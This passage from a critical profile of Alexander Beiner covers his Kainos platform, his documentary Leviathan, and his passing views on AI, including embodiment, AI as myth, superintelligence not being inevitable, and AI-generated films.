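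Reviewers have not pressed him on any of this, and an independent critical review is hard to find. Jules Evans, who calls Beiner a friend and also supplied an endorsement, praised the book in Ecstatic Integration's *The Bigger Picture* for combining several ways of knowing, quoting both scientists and DMT entities. He also liked its comparison of psychedelics with the internet, where people enter trance-like states and meet non-human influences that call for the same critical thinking. Beiner's publisher also quotes warm praise from Robin Carhart-Harris, who co-wrote both the Imperial DMT study and the 2021 study by Roseman and colleagues.

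A fair test would compare several years of decisions by an organisation whose members had used psychedelics with those of a similar organisation whose members had not. In the 2025 interview, Beiner names no school, company or public body that works better because of psychedelics.

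## How did Beiner come to write about AI, and what does he say?

Beiner started his Substack, then called The Bigger Picture, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, but AI has never been one of his main subjects. My Podcast Data lists 18 episodes of his podcast from October 2023 to January 2026, and the only one with AI in its title is about art. None of the twelve Substack posts he published between 23 April and 9 July 2025 has AI in its title. He mostly comments on AI in passing, while introducing conversations about other subjects.

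### From The Bigger Picture to Kainos

Beiner wrote 35 features and articles in his Substack's first year. By his own count, they had over 750,000 views and he had close to 30,000 subscribers. The paying subscribers gave him a regular income.

He relaunched it as Kainos in January 2025. He told Psychedelics Today that in ancient Greek, *neos* means new in form and *kainos* means new in substance. He wanted the platform to bring out stories, people and perspectives that were new in substance.

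The change was smaller than the name suggests, since Kainos kept the same Substack address and podcast feed. The tagline of Beiner's *The Bigger Picture Podcast* had listed popular culture, philosophy, psychology, spirituality and psychedelics. *Kainos*, his description of the new platform, keeps the first four, drops psychedelics and adds alternative economics. Neither list includes AI. The bigger difference is that Beiner now describes Kainos as a studio as well as a publication, and makes films there.

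Subscriptions cost $6 a month in 2025. Founding members can also join live monthly sessions with guests from the films and with teachers of various practices. Beiner also sells courses. "Breathing in Culture", in November 2024, combined weekly breathwork in small groups with talks by writers. "Sensemaking 102", in June 2025, covered myth, power, economics, technology, systems and meaning. Many of his podcast guests teach on these courses, so his interviews often advertise them too. He gives no income figures, so it is unclear whether subscriptions or courses bring in more.

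### Does intelligence need a body?

Apart from his 2023 conference talk on DMT, Beiner's earliest substantial comment on AI was in his 1 December 2023 introduction to an interview with the poet Sophie Strand. He began with the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's phrase "the medium is the message", meaning that the form of a communication matters as much as its content. Beiner finds the same idea in creation myths in which the universe is spoken or danced into existence. He thinks the way a world comes into being shows people what kind of world it is.

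He then applied this to AI, whose medium he described as cut off from the embodied world and "held in distant servers and immortal algorithms". He compared it with "mortal computing", an idea that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was researching. In an ordinary digital computer, the software is separate from the hardware, so engineers can copy a trained AI model onto another computer and it will work the same way. A mortal computer would learn in a way that depended on the physical peculiarities of its own hardware. It could use much less energy, but nobody could copy what it had learned, which would be lost if the hardware broke.

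For Beiner, this brings back the old problem of whether a mind without a body can be alive. He does not solve it, and it combines two questions that are better kept apart, whether something is alive and whether it is conscious. A plant is alive but probably not conscious, and a conscious computer program, if there could be one, might not be alive. Mortal computing would not settle either question, because a chip that can break is still very different from a body that feels hunger and has to keep itself alive.

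Beiner does not claim that consciousness requires a body. In a 2025 Psychedelics Today interview, he called embodied experience the foundation of reality for human beings, but said he was making no claim about consciousness in general. In a conversation published in April 2025, he and McGilchrist discussed whether AI could become conscious. Beiner lists the topic in his notes without giving his own view.

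He also talked about AI in terms of myth. In February 2024 he discussed it, along with ritual and the idea of a living world, with Josh Schrei, who hosts the mythology podcast The Emerald. In March, the podcast Adventures Through The Mind released an interview with him. Its show notes list "whether AI will become a new god" and the effect of science fiction on how people see themselves among the topics (ATTMind, 2024). In April, the Psychedelic Podcast put AI in the title of its interview with him, but none of the highlights listed in Third Wave's *Navigating Complexity* is about AI. These notes are good evidence that AI interested him, but they do not include his arguments.

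The question about a new god is typical of Beiner, who had already used Moloch to explain what markets do to psychedelics. Myth can be good for describing how people treat a technology, for example if they start to obey it or make sacrifices for it, but it is much less useful for working out what the technology can do or how it might fail.

### *Leviathan*

Beiner's largest project at Kainos is *Leviathan*, an 81-minute documentary that he released free on Substack on 26 June 2025. In it, he and Whetham Allpress ask why social trust is breaking down and how people can find it again. They wrote the film together, Beiner directed, produced and narrated it, and Allpress edited it. Its working title was "Crossroads", and its final title comes from the sea monster in the Bible.

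The seven guests are a mix of Rebel Wisdom regulars and critics of the economy and technology. They include Vervaeke, Nora Bateson, Schrei, the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, and Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about digital media. The others are Minna Salami, a feminist theorist, and Alexa Firmenich, an environmentalist. Beiner later published the full interviews one at a time.

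Beiner told Psychedelics Today that he wanted to take the idea of Moloch further into human psychology. He asks why people, who are capable of a deep connection to the sacred, are also greedy and self-destructive. Much of his answer is about abstraction. He argues that people lose touch with their bodies and each other and get caught up in systems that refer only to themselves, such as money that exists only to make more money and cultural symbols that no longer point to anything real.

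Beiner's remedy starts with the body, because everyone has one. Two dancers appear throughout the film, and people who organise a screening can get a pack of conversation and embodiment exercises to use afterwards. Beiner thinks that people who breathed in unison for five minutes would still disagree about politics, but differently. This is plausible for people in the same room, but it is less clear how it would restore trust in governments or newspapers, since most people never meet those who run them.

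AI is not the film's main subject. The synopsis lists sociology, myth, psychology, economics and systems theory, and Beiner did not mention AI when he described the film to Psychedelics Today. He did use AI expertise to make it, since the credits include thanks to the video artist Ari Kuschnir for "AI creative consultancy".

More than 50 people offered to host screenings, and by May 2025 Beiner was planning them in 45 cities, in venues from living rooms to theatres. Geert Lovink (2025), a Dutch media theorist who had followed some of Rebel Wisdom's online events during the pandemic, wrote about the film on nettime, a long-running mailing list for criticism of internet culture. In *Leviathan, a film by Alexander Beiner*, he described it as "an odd mix" of familiar technology criticism and a deeper "new age" reading of recent events, which he called progressive spiritual historicism. He wondered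 whether the film might represent one possible coalition against the politics of Trump, Geert Wilders and Viktor Orbán.

David Garcia (2025) replied the next day. He found the film ambitious and entertaining, and liked that it put the collapse of trust at the centre of the present crisis. But he thought it borrowed too much from Adam Curtis, the British documentary-maker known for his montages of archive footage, without Curtis's gift for surprising combinations. He was also unconvinced by the central argument, writing that blaming abstract thought and a monster "did not carry much explanatory power for me".

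Garcia's second criticism is more serious. Money, law and writing are abstractions thousands of years old, so abstraction alone cannot explain why trust collapses in one country or decade and not in another. Beiner had written that May that thirty years on the internet had led many people to confuse theory with reality. This more recent cause is a better explanation, but it puts most of the blame on the internet. He also accepts that people need abstraction to imagine solutions, so it is hard to tell how much he thinks is too much.

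### "AI superintelligence isn't inevitable"

Beiner made his most direct statement about the future of AI on 17 December 2025, when he introduced an interview with the social scientist Riane Eisler. In her 1987 book *The Chalice and the Blade*, Eisler argued that many prehistoric groups lived in "partnership societies", where men and women worked together and the gap between rich and poor was small. She argued that later cultures organised themselves around domination.

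Beiner concludes that societies have more choice than people think. He argues that human culture may be the most changeable part of reality, because it depends so much on how people grow up, what they think and what they choose. He accepts that geography and social forces also shape people in ways they cannot control. But he thinks people have enough freedom that extractive capitalism, narcissistic leaders and AI superintelligence (usually meaning AI far more capable than any human) are not inevitable.

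Archaeologists have disputed Eisler's account of prehistory, but Beiner's argument doesn't depend much on it. He only needs cultures to vary and change, which they obviously do. The harder problem is that an outcome can depend entirely on human choices and still be very difficult to prevent. Every AI company might prefer to slow down, for example, but keep going because it expects its rivals to. Beiner calls this kind of trap Moloch, but he doesn't discuss it here or explain how the companies could get out of it.

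He also wrote that the "dominator model" was reaching "the limit of what it can extract, control and mimic", a theme he said he had explored in *Leviathan*. "Mimic" may refer to AI, which learns partly by imitating what people have made. If he meant that AI was close to its technical limits, he was wrong, because the leading systems have become far more capable in the year since. He may only have meant that people would find AI's products empty, which is harder to check because it is a prediction about taste.

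### AI films and ChatGPT

Beiner is much more enthusiastic about AI as a tool for artists. Around August 2024, his friend Kuschnir sent him an AI-generated film of Donald Trump drinking ayahuasca. Beiner was "blown away" and helped promote the film, which reached a million views in less than a week. In May 2025 he recommended another Kuschnir film, in which world leaders have psychological and spiritual awakenings. He called the films a powerful form of art and a reminder that "the implausible can become real".

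Beiner sees these videos as an alternative to cynicism because they imagine a better future without hiding behind irony. Nobody is likely to think Trump really drank ayahuasca on camera, but realistic fake videos of politicians can damage trust, the subject of Beiner's own documentary, and AI tools have made them easier to produce since 2024. Beiner is also not a disinterested critic, since Kuschnir worked on *Leviathan* and was due to teach on his "New Ways of Knowing" course in January 2026. That month, Beiner also recommended a workshop on AI film-making run by Kuschnir and Schuyler Brown.

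Beiner also uses ChatGPT for research. He told Psychedelics Today that it had led him to realise that the main thesis of *Leviathan* closely matched an idea of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, whose work he knew only a little about. This is a good way to find something to read, but someone who knows only a little about Lacan's work can't easily judge whether the match is real.

### Regulation, alignment and a pause

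In his podcast notes and the Psychedelics Today interview, Beiner takes no position on AI regulation, a pause in AI development, or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The interviewer, Joe Moore, mentioned "the catastrophe that is AI" in passing while describing an investor who wanted to fund a nautical mini-golf club. Beiner responded to the part about mini-golf and did not take up the remark about AI.

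Beiner's views on bureaucracy suggest that he might find AI regulation difficult to support in practice. In May 2025 he wrote that taking apart excessive bureaucracy was essential for healthy change, although he criticised how Trump and Musk were doing it. He gave the example of a collapsed motorway bridge in Pennsylvania, which the governor had rebuilt in 12 days by declaring an emergency and avoiding the usual rules. He was also interested in bureaucracy as an "addiction to abstraction". Any serious AI regulator would need a good deal of bureaucracy, including tests, reports and inspectors.

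But Beiner is open to some rules for technology. He has praised Haidt's school phone rules, though he has not proposed anything similar for AI.

As a personal protest against technology companies, Beiner decided in May 2025 to limit his Instagram account to 69,000 followers, because he was "sick of feeding the technofeudal machine". "Technofeudal" refers to the idea, popularised by Varoufakis, that big platforms behave like feudal lords and charge others to use their land. Beiner borrowed the principle of a steady-state economy, which stops growing before it uses up the planet's resources, and asked whether people's attention might have a similar limit. The account soon grew to 69,100, and he joked that he was removing followers who weren't doing anything. By October he was planning to publish some Kainos videos only on YouTube and Instagram.
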